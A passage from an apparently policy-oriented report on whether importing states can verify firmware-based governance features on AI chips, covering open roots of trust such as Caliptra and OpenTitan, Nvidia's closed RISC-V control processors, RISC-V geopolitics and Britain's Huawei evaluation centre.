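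### When the start-up code gives a false report

This works only if the ROM code performs steps 3 and 4 as published. Suppose instead that it contains extra instructions that load a harmful binary B but use the fingerprint of the published binary A in every calculation. The engineers have read A and rebuilt it correctly. The certificate contains A's fingerprint, and the signing key is the one A would have had, so the comparison in step 5 succeeds and nothing afterwards reveals the failure at step 4.

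When the maker keeps the ROM code secret, the engineers cannot rule this out, even if they have all the other source code. Caliptra's developers publish their ROM code, so the engineers can read what it is supposed to do. They still need to know whether the chip in front of them contains that code, and an altered ROM could return the published fingerprint. Baker and colleagues compare this to Thompson's compiler, since in both cases the thing under suspicion does the checking. They propose stripping down sample chips and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first start-up code. They expect ordinary attestation to catch cruder tampering without such scans.

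OpenTitan, another open root of trust, checks its permanent memory (ROM) with a separate circuit instead of code. Google's *ROM Controller Technical Specification* describes how this circuit hashes the ROM just after the chip starts. The check would catch someone who altered only the ROM, but the same foundry makes the ROM and the circuit, so a determined saboteur there could change both.

A stolen secret would allow a false report even if the ROM works correctly. Someone at the factory who kept a copy of s₀ could write firmware that computes A's key and signs with it while running B. To counter an attacker who obtains the chip's underlying secret before delivery, Caliptra's specification lets the owner burn random values into the chip on arrival. These values change the chip's later keys, so the old copy is no longer enough to compute them. The owner has to register the new identity through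 a channel that the attacker cannot intercept, and the method does not protect chips that go back through the supply chain for repair.

Accidental mistakes in the ROM also matter, because nobody can update this permanent memory after manufacture. NCC Group (2023), an outside security firm, reviewed Caliptra before its first release and found a high-risk flaw in the code that checks firmware. A malicious host chip could have exploited the flaw, but the developers still had time to correct the design.

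### Who decides what the chip runs

An importing state could confirm that all five conditions hold and still have no control over future firmware updates. Without the manufacturer's signing key, the chip's owner can read an update but cannot remove a function, correct a mistake or replace it with its own version.

Declining the update may not be a real choice either. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a firmware update that would add expiring licences to chips, including those already sold. Where the law could not compel an owner to install the update, the United States could make installation a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Each chip would also store the lowest firmware version it accepts in a counter that can only go up. This would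 stop owners from returning to firmware without the licence check, but it would also stop an importing state from returning to the last version its engineers had approved.

In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to recognise the regulator's licences. Whoever signs the firmware can therefore replace the regulator by changing that key. An importing state might negotiate a share in issuing licences and see its own key in the published source, but it would lose that share if a later update removed the key.

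The open designs give the chip's owner some control over its firmware. Under Caliptra's specification, both the manufacturer and the owner sign the firmware. If the chip's fuses contain the fingerprint of the owner's key, the chip refuses firmware that lacks either signature, so neither side can change it alone. OpenTitan goes further by allowing ownership transfer, after which the owner's key approves the owner's part of the software. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents this as a move away from joint signing, leaving the owner "in full control of your own update schedule". The start-up code that runs beneath the owner's software still comes from the chip's creator.

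If the owner fully controlled the firmware, it could delete the location check, which would defeat the purpose of a governance feature. Requiring two signatures, one from each side, suits both states better, because the importing state can keep a version it has examined and the exporting state knows that nobody has removed the feature. However, either state can also block an urgent security fix. Proposals for rival states extend the arrangement to a quorum of several signers. Baker and colleagues add that someone must be able to revoke the key of a designer who abuses it, which would stop the abuse but would not give the owner a key to sign with.

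A signature also does not show that everyone received the same firmware. A manufacturer under pressure could sign a special version for one country's data centres. In a talk scheduled for an October 2026 industry summit, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose recording every package of a server's management firmware in a public log whose entries cannot be removed (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). If chip makers did the same for accelerators, an importing state could reject any version missing from the log, and a secret version would be hard to use without leaving evidence.

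### OpenTitan, Caliptra and the chips around them

Google launched OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a British non-profit company that now maintains it. The project publishes the source design, tests and documentation, and OpenTitan's *Device Software* includes the ROM code and the boot stage that follows it. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton started producing the first chip in February 2025, according to OpenTitan's timeline, and Google announced in March 2026 that it was shipping in Chromebooks. Google also expected to have the chip in its data centres later that year. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked both early and production chips for its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, and its findings led the designers to strengthen the chips.

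The Nuvoton part is a separate security chip, not a component of an AI accelerator. OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling for building into larger chips. In October 2025 Rivos, a start-up designing processors for AI servers, announced that it had loaded the security credentials into a root of trust based on Darjeeling. This engineering milestone is still some way from an accelerator on sale.

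Caliptra is closer to the chips that export controls cover. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded it in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists processors, GPUs and storage drives as its intended hosts. The founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Anyone may use the source design and firmware under a free licence. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so space is no obstacle to including it.

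It is less clear which companies have included Caliptra in their chips. The specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to using it, but does not name any models. At the Hot Chips conference, Microsoft (2025) presented Caliptra as part of the security design of Azure, its cloud service. None of these documents identifies an AI accelerator on sale that includes Caliptra, although two of its founders sell most of the world's GPUs.

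A buyer should not rely on the name on a data sheet. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, and that a verifier would have to confirm how it is functionally connected to the rest of the chip. A maker could include a genuine Caliptra block that answers attestation requests but use a separate circuit, with an unpublished design, to start the accelerator. The published source would accurately describe the Caliptra block, but the block would not control anything on the chip.

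A milder form of the problem can arise without deception. In what the specification calls passive mode, the host chip's own ROM code measures the host's first firmware and passes the measurement to Caliptra, which stores and signs it. If the host's ROM code is closed and passes on a wrong measurement, Caliptra will sign it even if Caliptra itself has no flaws. Version 2.0 added a mode in which Caliptra authenticates and measures the firmware for the rest of the chip, which is much better for an importing state. However, the specification still leaves the physical integration to the maker. Engineers can load altered firmware and see whether the accelerator refuses to start. That test would expose a crude decoy, but it could miss a backdoor that the maker had kept for itself.

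### A correctness proof for one processor

Firmware that matches its source can still misbehave if the processor executes it incorrectly. OpenTitan's processor core, Ibex, is an open RISC-V design, and lowRISC has proved that Ibex's source design agrees with the formal RISC-V specification. Given the same inputs, Ibex will perform the same memory operations as the specification defines, in the same order, however long it runs.

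The method starts from a version of the RISC-V rules written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets exactly. Software turns these rules into a reference circuit that calculates what a single instruction, interrupt or failed instruction fetch should do. A proof program then compares Ibex with the reference on about 900 properties. It proves most of them by induction, showing that if a property holds for one or two steps, it must hold for the next, and so holds however long the processor runs. It uses properties it has already proved as assumptions in later proofs.

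The current version of the proof uses only free, open software and takes less than 45 minutes on a good computer, so an importing state can repeat it without asking anyone for a licence. Earlier versions needed a commercial tool. The proof also covers cases that testing would miss. If an implant triggered by a secret 64-bit number changed a memory operation that the proof covers, the software would find a counterexample.

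lowRISC acknowledges gaps in how the proof handles the fetching of instructions and behaviour that the RISC-V specification leaves open, and the result applies to one precise configuration of Ibex. It considers these caveats relatively minor. They deserve more weight when the designer may be hostile, because the cases that a specification leaves undefined are a natural place to hide a function. The proof also concerns the order of memory operations and not their timing, so a circuit that leaked a key through small delays could pass. It does not cover OpenTitan's encryption circuits, its key storage or the firmware, and it cannot detect a change made after the source design, a real concern given that researchers have simulated an implant in an Ibex core. An AI accelerator is vastly larger than Ibex, but the small processor that guards its start-up need not be.

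### What Nvidia and AMD have published

The accelerators that importing states buy are much less open. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux GPU driver modules, but these run on the host computer, and the firmware for the GPU's own control processor remained a signed binary. Petrie found little public documentation of the security features on AI chips. He quotes an Nvidia brief on the H100 that describes a separate device checking the GPU's firmware before letting it start, with protection against older versions and a way to revoke keys. A manufacturer needs these functions to control the firmware, but they do not help a customer read it.

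AMD promotes its newest accelerators with ROCm, which it describes as open software. ROCm runs mainly on the host, where it prepares work for the accelerator. AMD's open Linux driver has traditionally loaded the accelerator's firmware as precompiled binaries, so ROCm's openness does not show that buyers can inspect the firmware.

Nvidia has gone further with Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool that it now plans to make compulsory for foreign neoclouds. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it described the tool as optional and promised to open-source the agent, the program that customers install on their servers. Nvidia (2026) published version 0.3.4 of the agent on 3 March under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute the source.

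Reading the agent's source code is worthwhile for a buyer, partly because the agent collects much more than identity and location. It records the GPUs' power, temperature and use, the server's processor, memory, disk and network activity, and details of drivers and software containers. Someone with a few months of these records could probably tell when a company was training a large model. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, and customers can write sample output to a local file to see what it collects. Since the agent runs on the customer's own server, they can also record what data leaves the server.

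Only the agent is open source. Nvidia's installation instructions show that it depends on a package labelled proprietary, so the published source doesn't cover everything the customer installs. The agent sends its data to Nvidia's own service, and the data fields listed in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes include the machine's location and the result of its verification check.

That check has the weakness described at FOSDEM. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and the agent sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that nobody has tampered with the firmware since it left Nvidia, but it doesn't tell the customer what Nvidia put in it. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so owners of the older H100 and H200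 can't use this check.

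## RISC-V and the wish for independence from foreign chip designers

Nvidia's GPUs contain many RISC-V processors whose firmware the owner mostly cannot read. This is a good reason to doubt the common view among supporters of open chips that RISC-V is the hardware counterpart of open-source firmware. RISC-V does, however, let an importing state design its own processors. That could make foreign governance features easier to accept, or it could help the state do without foreign chips.

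### What RISC-V opens and what it leaves closed

The RISC-V documents specify the binary code for each instruction and the effect it must have on the processor's memory and internal state. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010. RISC-V International, a non-profit association, now maintains the instruction set and leaves open-source hardware projects to other organisations. Companies may use the standard in open or proprietary products.

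Intel and Arm also publish manuals for their instruction sets, so an importing state's engineers can already read what an Intel processor is supposed to do. But they would need a licence to build a compatible one, and Arm's usual terms prevent its licensees from publishing source designs. RISC-V removes these legal obstacles because nobody owns the instruction set, so lowRISC could publish Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan. Designers can also keep a RISC-V processor secret, and CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* notes that start-ups such as SiFive and Tenstorrent license theirs commercially.

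The instruction set, source design, layout and firmware can each be open or closed, as these products show.

| Product | Instruction set | Source design | Layout | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel laptop processor started with coreboot | Intel's own | Closed | Closed | Mostly open |
| Control processor in an Nvidia GPU | RISC-V with private additions | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed |
| SiFive core in a customer's chip | RISC-V | For licensees only | Closed | Customer's choice |
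| XiangShan, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | RISC-V | Open | Unpublished | Chip maker's choice |
| Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip | RISC-V | Open, apart from some analogue circuits | Unpublished | Open start-up code |
| Basilisk, from ETH Zurich | RISC-V | Open | Open | Open |

ETH Zurich could publish the layout of Basilisk, a research chip that can run Linux, because the German institute that manufactured the chip publishes the design rules and standard cells for its 130-nanometre process, a generation of technology that was new around 2001. Foundries that make advanced chips share the equivalent information only under non-disclosure agreements. Nvidia could not publish the layout of an H100 without TSMC's consent, whatever instruction set the chip's processors used.

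### The RISC-V processors inside Nvidia's GPUs

In 2016, Nvidia began replacing Falcon, its own small control processor, with RISC-V cores that it designs itself. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) reports that each chip usually has 10 to 40 of these cores and that Nvidia shipped more than a billion of them in 2024. They run functions such as power management, video and security. AI arithmetic runs on separate CUDA cores, which use Nvidia's own instruction set and are controlled by the RISC-V cores, according to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024). CSIS wrongly states that the CUDA cores themselves rely on RISC-V.

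Three of the control processors matter most to a suspicious buyer. The first, the Foundation Security Processor, is the GPU's root of trust. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, on the Hopper and Blackwell generations it starts from permanent memory at power-on and checks the signature on a second program, which then checks and starts the main control firmware. That firmware runs on the GPU System Processor, which has full access to the GPU, including its memory. The third processor, SEC2, appears to hold the chip's identity key and sign its attestation reports. If Nvidia added a location check or an expiring licence through firmware, it would probably run on one of these three.

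In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, tried to work out how three RISC-V processors on Nvidia's H100 GPU protect a customer's data. The processors' use of RISC-V was little help because their firmware is closed and can't be observed running from outside the GPU. The researchers instead altered the open Linux driver to record which processor each request went to, used modified libraries to observe Nvidia's closed software on the host, and compared the results with the company's patents.

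This gave the researchers a plausible but incomplete account of the design. An Nvidia talk had said that the Foundation Security Processor performs attestation, while the patents give the job to SEC2, and the researchers could not establish the exact details. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a customer worried about a dishonest cloud company. But an importing state that distrusts the manufacturer would doubt those same processors, and would want to know which one signs the reports and what code it runs.

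The main control firmware is at least available as a file. It comes with the driver and runs by default on GPUs that support it, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*. Nvidia supplied Linux with 62 megabytes of firmware binaries for three generations of graphics cards, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. An engineer who blogs at threedots.ovh examined an earlier release and found a 39-megabyte RISC-V program from which Nvidia had removed the function names. The engineer also observed that the firmware now does much of the driver's old work, so Nvidia could open-source its Linux driver without publishing that code.

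RISC-V does make such a file somewhat easier to study. Free tools can turn the binary back into a list of instructions, and the public standard covers all of them except Nvidia's private additions. If the whole 39 megabytes consisted of four-byte instructions, there would be almost ten million, and reading one per second would take an engineer nearly four months of continuous work. The next release would then need the same review. The list also would not describe the circuits. A correctness proof like the one for Ibex needs the source design, which only Nvidia has for its own cores.

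Nvidia designed an extension called pointer masking, which lets software keep a security label in the unused part of a memory address, and submitted it to RISC-V International, which adopted it. Other companies now use the extension. Nvidia shared the rule for what the instructions should do but kept its circuit designs private. CSIS cites this arrangement to reassure American policymakers that companies can help write the standard without revealing their designs, but it is less reassuring to an importing state that wants to inspect those designs.

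### Why states adopt it

Governments that promote RISC-V are usually more interested in building chips than in inspecting them. Their first reason, including for Beijing, is that no foreign government can withdraw the licence. In May 2019, after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, Arm told its staff to suspend business with the company. Arm later concluded that it could keep licensing its main designs, but Huawei had spent months unsure whether it could use Arm's instruction set in its phones. In a letter to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Democratic senator Mark Warner complained that Chinese companies can sell RISC-V chips without an American or British licence that the bureau could withhold (Warner, 2025).

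A free instruction set also helps states train designers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026) says that multimillion-dollar fees once kept start-ups out of high-end chip design. Universities can now have students build a complete processor and publish it. Engineers trained this way could later examine imported processors and help their state judge the governance features in them.

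States also value the freedom to add instructions. A company can put private ones into its own chips, as Nvidia has, or propose them for the common standard. According to 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the work on a memory protection method that RISC-V International's board approved in August 2026. This freedom also makes more work for inspectors, who have to establish what every private instruction does.

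RISC-V removes only one kind of dependence. A state with its own processor design still needs software to turn the design into a layout, a foundry to make the chip and, for AI, fast memory, all of which the exporting state can restrict.

### The programmes in China, Europe and India

China has by far the largest RISC-V effort. In April 2026 a vice-minister named RISC-V among the industry ministry's priorities for 2026 to 2030, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had launched a new version of its open-source processor, XiangShan, and an operating system called Ruyi, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *China builds open RISC-V chip platform with Xiangshan, Ruyi OS* (2026). Alibaba's research arm has a faster design, the XuanTie C950, which runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz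 and, by 快科技's account, has been adapted to AI models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The market research firm Frost & Sullivan estimates that China's market for RISC-V main control chips grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion (about $5.5 billion) in 2025, and expects it to reach 219.4 billion by 2030 (Zhang, 2026, *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry*). The forecast implies that growth will slow from roughly 140 per cent a year to about 42 per cent. These figures measure sales, not state spending. CSIS notes that companies worldwide have so far adopted RISC-V mostly for embedded processors, which control a device from inside.

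The European Union's main project is Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe (DARE), which began in 2025. Its 38 organisations are developing three chiplets (small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package), one of them for AI. According to CSIS, the project has €240 million over six years from EuroHPC, a public-private partnership for supercomputing. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China in a single quarter of 2026 were worth roughly nine times that amount. DARE's budget is enough to train designers and produce useful processors, but not to match the leading AI companies.

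India works on a smaller scale. CSIS describes the Shakti family of processors from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the government's Digital India RISC-V programme, but gives no funding figure for either. In February 2025 the institute and India's space agency announced a Shakti-based controller for spacecraft, made at a government factory in Chandigarh. This is a sensible choice for a state that wants control over the chips in its satellites, but the controller is very different from a processor for training AI.

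### How far RISC-V chips are from the leading AI chips

The choice of instruction set has little to do with the gap. Nvidia and AMD developed their own instruction sets for AI arithmetic, as CSET explained in a 2024 commentary, and a rival can do the same without RISC-V. Huawei did so for its Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia. The city of Shenzhen's five-year plan, published in May 2026, explicitly promised support for Ascend, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen 15th FYP backs Huawei Ascend* (2026).

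Some companies build AI accelerators around RISC-V. Tenstorrent's Blackhole card, which went on sale in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 512 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022 and now two generations old, has 80 gigabytes and reads it at about 3,350 gigabytes a second. Memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate text with a large model, and Blackhole reads memory less than a sixth as fast as the H100. Blackhole is much cheaper, and buyers can connect many cards, which narrows the difference in cost but leaves them with more machines to link and power. Tenstorrent is also a North American company, so a state that wanted to escape American control would gain little by switching to it.

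General-purpose processors are closer. Every AI server has a host processor, which prepares the data and assigns work to the GPU. Nvidia announced in 2025 that CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, would support RISC-V hosts. A year later it presented the technical requirements at the Hot Chips conference and named SiFive as a partner. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says that broader use of RISC-V server processors may still be two generations away. The industry has agreed on a common specification for RISC-V servers, removing what TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* describes as the main standards barrier to entering data centres.

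### The move to Switzerland and the proposals in Washington

The organisation behind RISC-V began in the United States, and the technology had Pentagon support. Reuters' *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears* reported in 2019 that the organisation would move because, according to its chief executive, Calista Redmond, members feared "possible geopolitical disruption". Members around the world had said they would be much more comfortable if it were not American. It completed the move in March 2020. RISC-V International says that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V and that the move avoided none. CSIS says the purpose was to avoid possibly breaching American sanctions on members such as Huawei. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can prepare for sanctions that do not yet apply to it.

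In October 2023 several members of Congress pressed the Biden administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V, The Standard's *US China tech war RISC-V chip technology emerges as new battleground* reports. One proposal would have required any American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023). Eighteen lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department that November. The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

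Warner was still asking for action in September 2025, when he wrote that Chinese companies make up nearly half of RISC-V International's board. They include Huawei and Phytium, he wrote, which are both on the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. He asked the bureau to consider using its "deemed export" powers when American firms contribute to projects that listed companies help govern. Under those powers, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it. His request is narrower than the 2023 proposal, and he acknowledges that the bureau has long treated most open-source technology as outside its rules.

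CSET considers restrictions on RISC-V legally doubtful and likely to backfire. Washington cannot stop the Swiss association behind RISC-V from publishing the standard or admitting Chinese members, so it could only keep Americans out. When the controls on Huawei drove American companies out of telecoms standards bodies in 2019, the Commerce Department had to create an exemption to let them back in. A similar rule for RISC-V would reduce American influence over the standard.

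The damage to governance features would be more direct. An American chip maker that wanted to develop a processor for location checks with Chinese or Indian reviewers would need to discuss unfinished designs with them. Under the 2023 proposal, the company would have needed a licence before it could start working with the Chinese reviewers. The US government could thus be asking foreign buyers to trust an open design while stopping American companies from working on it with them.

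### A common base or a way out

On one reading, RISC-V's spread gives exporting and importing states a common foundation for a governance processor, such as the guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal. Neither side could withdraw the instruction set from the other, and their companies already write it together. China has 89 institutional members in RISC-V International and the United States has 87, according to 快科技, and they hold 50 and 38 per cent of the places in the highest membership class. Nvidia's pointer masking and the memory-protection method from Shanghai went into the same standard. In July 2026 an Alibaba vice-president said that companies around the world were still building one ecosystem, as Shen (2026) reports in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*. Alibaba sells RISC-V designs, so it has an interest in saying this, but the membership figures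 and the adopted standards support its claim.

RISC-V would also suit a governance processor technically. Such a processor has to check signatures, measure time and store a key, so a small and fairly slow core is enough. The gap in AI performance therefore hardly matters. OpenTitan shows that such a core can be open and reach production. The national programmes also produce engineers who have designed RISC-V processors and could review one from abroad.

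On this reading, chip makers have an opportunity that they have mostly declined so far. Nvidia could publish the source designs and firmware of its security processors without opening the rest of the GPU, but it has not, even though no owner of the instruction set could object because the processors use RISC-V. Engineers from both countries have agreed on what instructions should do, but agreeing on who may stop a chip from working is far harder.

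On the other reading, states adopt RISC-V to stop using the exporter's chips, and a governance feature has no effect on chips that nobody imports. China's policy fits this reading well. MIIT's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, which covers 2025 and 2026, calls for replacing imported semiconductors and making supply chains immune to export controls, according to the summary accompanying its translation. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also fit. A government with these aims might welcome an open governance processor and learn from its design while still buying fewer imported chips.

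The evidence that China is moving away from American chips is much stronger than the evidence that RISC-V makes this possible. China's replacement for Nvidia's GPUs is mainly Huawei's Ascend, which would exist without RISC-V. How soon Ascend can replace them depends on foundries, memory and software. Restricting RISC-V would do little to keep China buying American accelerators, and opening the design of a governance processor would probably do little either.

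India and the European Union, by contrast, have no accelerator close to the leading ones, and their programmes are too small to produce one soon. They will go on buying from abroad while their engineers become better at reading processor designs. Nvidia's support for RISC-V hosts may make these purchases easier to defend at home, because a state could run its own processor in each server and still buy the GPUs. An open governance processor would have its best chance of acceptance with buyers like these, provided that the exporter published enough of the design for their engineers to examine it and allowed them to do so.

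## Inspection on the importing state's behalf

Many importing states have too few chip engineers to review a foreign design thoroughly, and makers rarely publish everything a thorough review requires. Such a state can ask a laboratory to inspect the product on its behalf. The laboratory can read secret designs under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else then has to trust the laboratory.

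1. Who employs the inspectors?
2. What may they see?
3. Can they rebuild the product and compare it with what the customer received?
4. Who acts on their findings?

Some vendors offer little more than a reading room, where visitors read source code on the vendor's computers and can't take a copy. Visitors may well find honest mistakes, but they can't tell whether the vendor has left out code it wants to hide. A proper laboratory has both the code and the product, chooses its own tests, and reports to someone who can make the vendor or the customer act on the results.

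### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has tried such inspection more fully than any other country. In 2005 the telephone company BT signed a contract with Huawei for equipment in its national network. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers about the security question until 2006. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee expressed dismay at this in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The government did not set up an inspection centre until 2010, when Huawei was winning contracts with more operators, according to the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013).

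The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei fully funded the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 22 by January 2013. They were British nationals with security clearance, and their director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Even so, the committee called the arrangement "self-policing" and wanted GCHQ to employ the inspectors. Until they asked, its members had assumed that GCHQ already ran the centre.

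Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, rejected that recommendation in the UK Government's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it hard to show outsiders material that its own employees could see. Darroch also worried that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its customers. He gave GCHQ the leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff and created an oversight board chaired by GCHQ, with Huawei as deputy chair. GCHQ had the final decision if the members disagreed. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

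Judging by the results, the inspectors were independent enough. They severely criticised their employer's products for years, and the board, including its Huawei members, agreed the reports unanimously. Huawei's influence showed more in practical matters. Six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested in 2020 came late, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, although the board did not think the delays had harmed the work. The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

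The inspectors' access to code improved slowly. Huawei did not begin releasing all the code they needed, for both individual products and the underlying platform, until March 2012, about 16 months after the centre opened. By 2018 the inspectors had a new building, which British security teams had approved for sensitive work and Huawei's headquarters had approved for holding all its source code. They completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, had 39 staff at the end of that year, and aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

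The inspectors sent their findings at the same time to the affected operators, to Huawei and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on computer security. The NCSC could press Huawei for repairs, but operators had some freedom to ignore the inspectors. In 2013 only three of the five operators that used Huawei equipment used the evaluation centre. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* describes an operator that installed a text-message system despite problems the inspectors had raised. The operator was supposed to move to a version they could evaluate, but had not yet done so.

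### Matching the code to the equipment

The inspectors struggled most to show that the code they read was the code running in British networks. They first tried in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending them only the parts of the source that covered features British operators had bought. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code only since 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. When it resent the packages, each one contained more code than before.

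The board asked for "binary equivalence", which is a little looser than the exact match of a reproducible build. The inspectors had to build a version equivalent to the one Huawei shipped and be able to explain any differences. Huawei and the centre picked four products for a trial and, after much effort, got one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

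The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* traces the problem to the way Huawei built all its software. Huawei's virtual build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and several copies of the same tools, some of which could produce different output from the same source code. The inspectors in Banbury could not recreate many of these environments. They and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole build process than to continue product by product.

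By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, the centre had nevertheless verified eight builds. Huawei promised equivalence for all the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match was still a special project for one country rather than a normal result of Huawei's process.

The number of versions in use made the inspectors' work harder still. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a single worldwide product line, but the centre had no evidence of this and so could not rely on analysis done in other countries.

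Huawei's disorganization caused much of this delay, and a chip maker that designed its firmware for reproducible builds from the start could avoid it. But Huawei was also a willing participant with a strong commercial reason to succeed. A state that signs an inspection agreement before seeing the maker rebuild its own product may face a similarly long delay.

### Bad engineering and limited assurance

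The inspectors found widespread carelessness in the code. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common open-source library for encrypting internet traffic, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

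Some of the source code was misleading. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory, which check that the data fits the space available. In places the code named a safe function, but an instruction elsewhere made the compiler substitute an unsafe one. An inspector who missed that instruction would have approved code that the equipment did not run. The board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

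The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and the board repeated this judgement in 2019 and 2020. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went much further, saying the 2019 findings confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The board had not written this. Its opinion was about the defects the inspectors found, which is little evidence about anything they missed, and GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee years earlier that nobody could go through so much code and be sure of finding everything. A hostile designer could also hide a deliberate flaw more easily in bad code, because one more careless-looking mistake would hardly stand out.

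The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* and its successor, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), both concluded that the centre had done its part in assuring the government that any risks were "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the board reduced this to "limited assurance" because the inspectors could not trace the software in the networks back to the source code they had read, and because many circuit boards depended on other companies' software whose normal support would end in 2020.

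Fixing that second problem took years. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020. A further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter still to be fixed. In another case, the NCSC ordered Huawei to repair critical flaws in its broadband equipment and rewrite the code responsible. Huawei's first repair added a command that disabled some of the product's other defences.

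By doing its job well, the centre therefore reduced Britain's trust in Huawei. The board described the discoveries as a sign of "the model working properly". The inspectors' work meant the defects were fairly well understood, so the NCSC could still advise operators on how to manage them. Lower assurance did not lead immediately to a ban. In January 2020 the government was still prepared to let Huawei supply parts of British networks under restrictions, on conditions that included the centre continuing its work.

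### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

Six months later the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by 2027. The decision followed a change in the supply of chips for the equipment. The inspectors had not found a backdoor in those six months.

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, and Huawei began replacing American components. The centre started analysing the modified products in late 2019 and expected to need more hardware specialists. In its account of the sanctions, the NCSC says it first judged these changes manageable, and in January 2020 still thought the risk from Huawei's access products could be contained.

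On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology. Huawei designed many of its own chips and relied on such factories to make them. According to the UK Government's *Factsheet 5 policy context and background*, the NCSC concluded that Britain could no longer be confident that it could guarantee the security of future equipment affected by the new rules. The trade-press commentary *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* says the agency considered whether Huawei could buy general-purpose processors from other companies, or find someone to design and make chips largely without American tools. The NCSC thought it would be very hard to establish that the replacements were secure enough.

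The commentary accepts that reasoning but remarks that the earlier policy must have been poorly founded. The US government had also been pressing Britain to drop Huawei, and some members of the governing party were openly rebelling over the company, so the technical argument may have been convenient. It was still sound, because although the NCSC had learned a great deal from ten years of inspecting particular products from one supply chain, much of that knowledge would not have applied to equipment built around unfamiliar chips.

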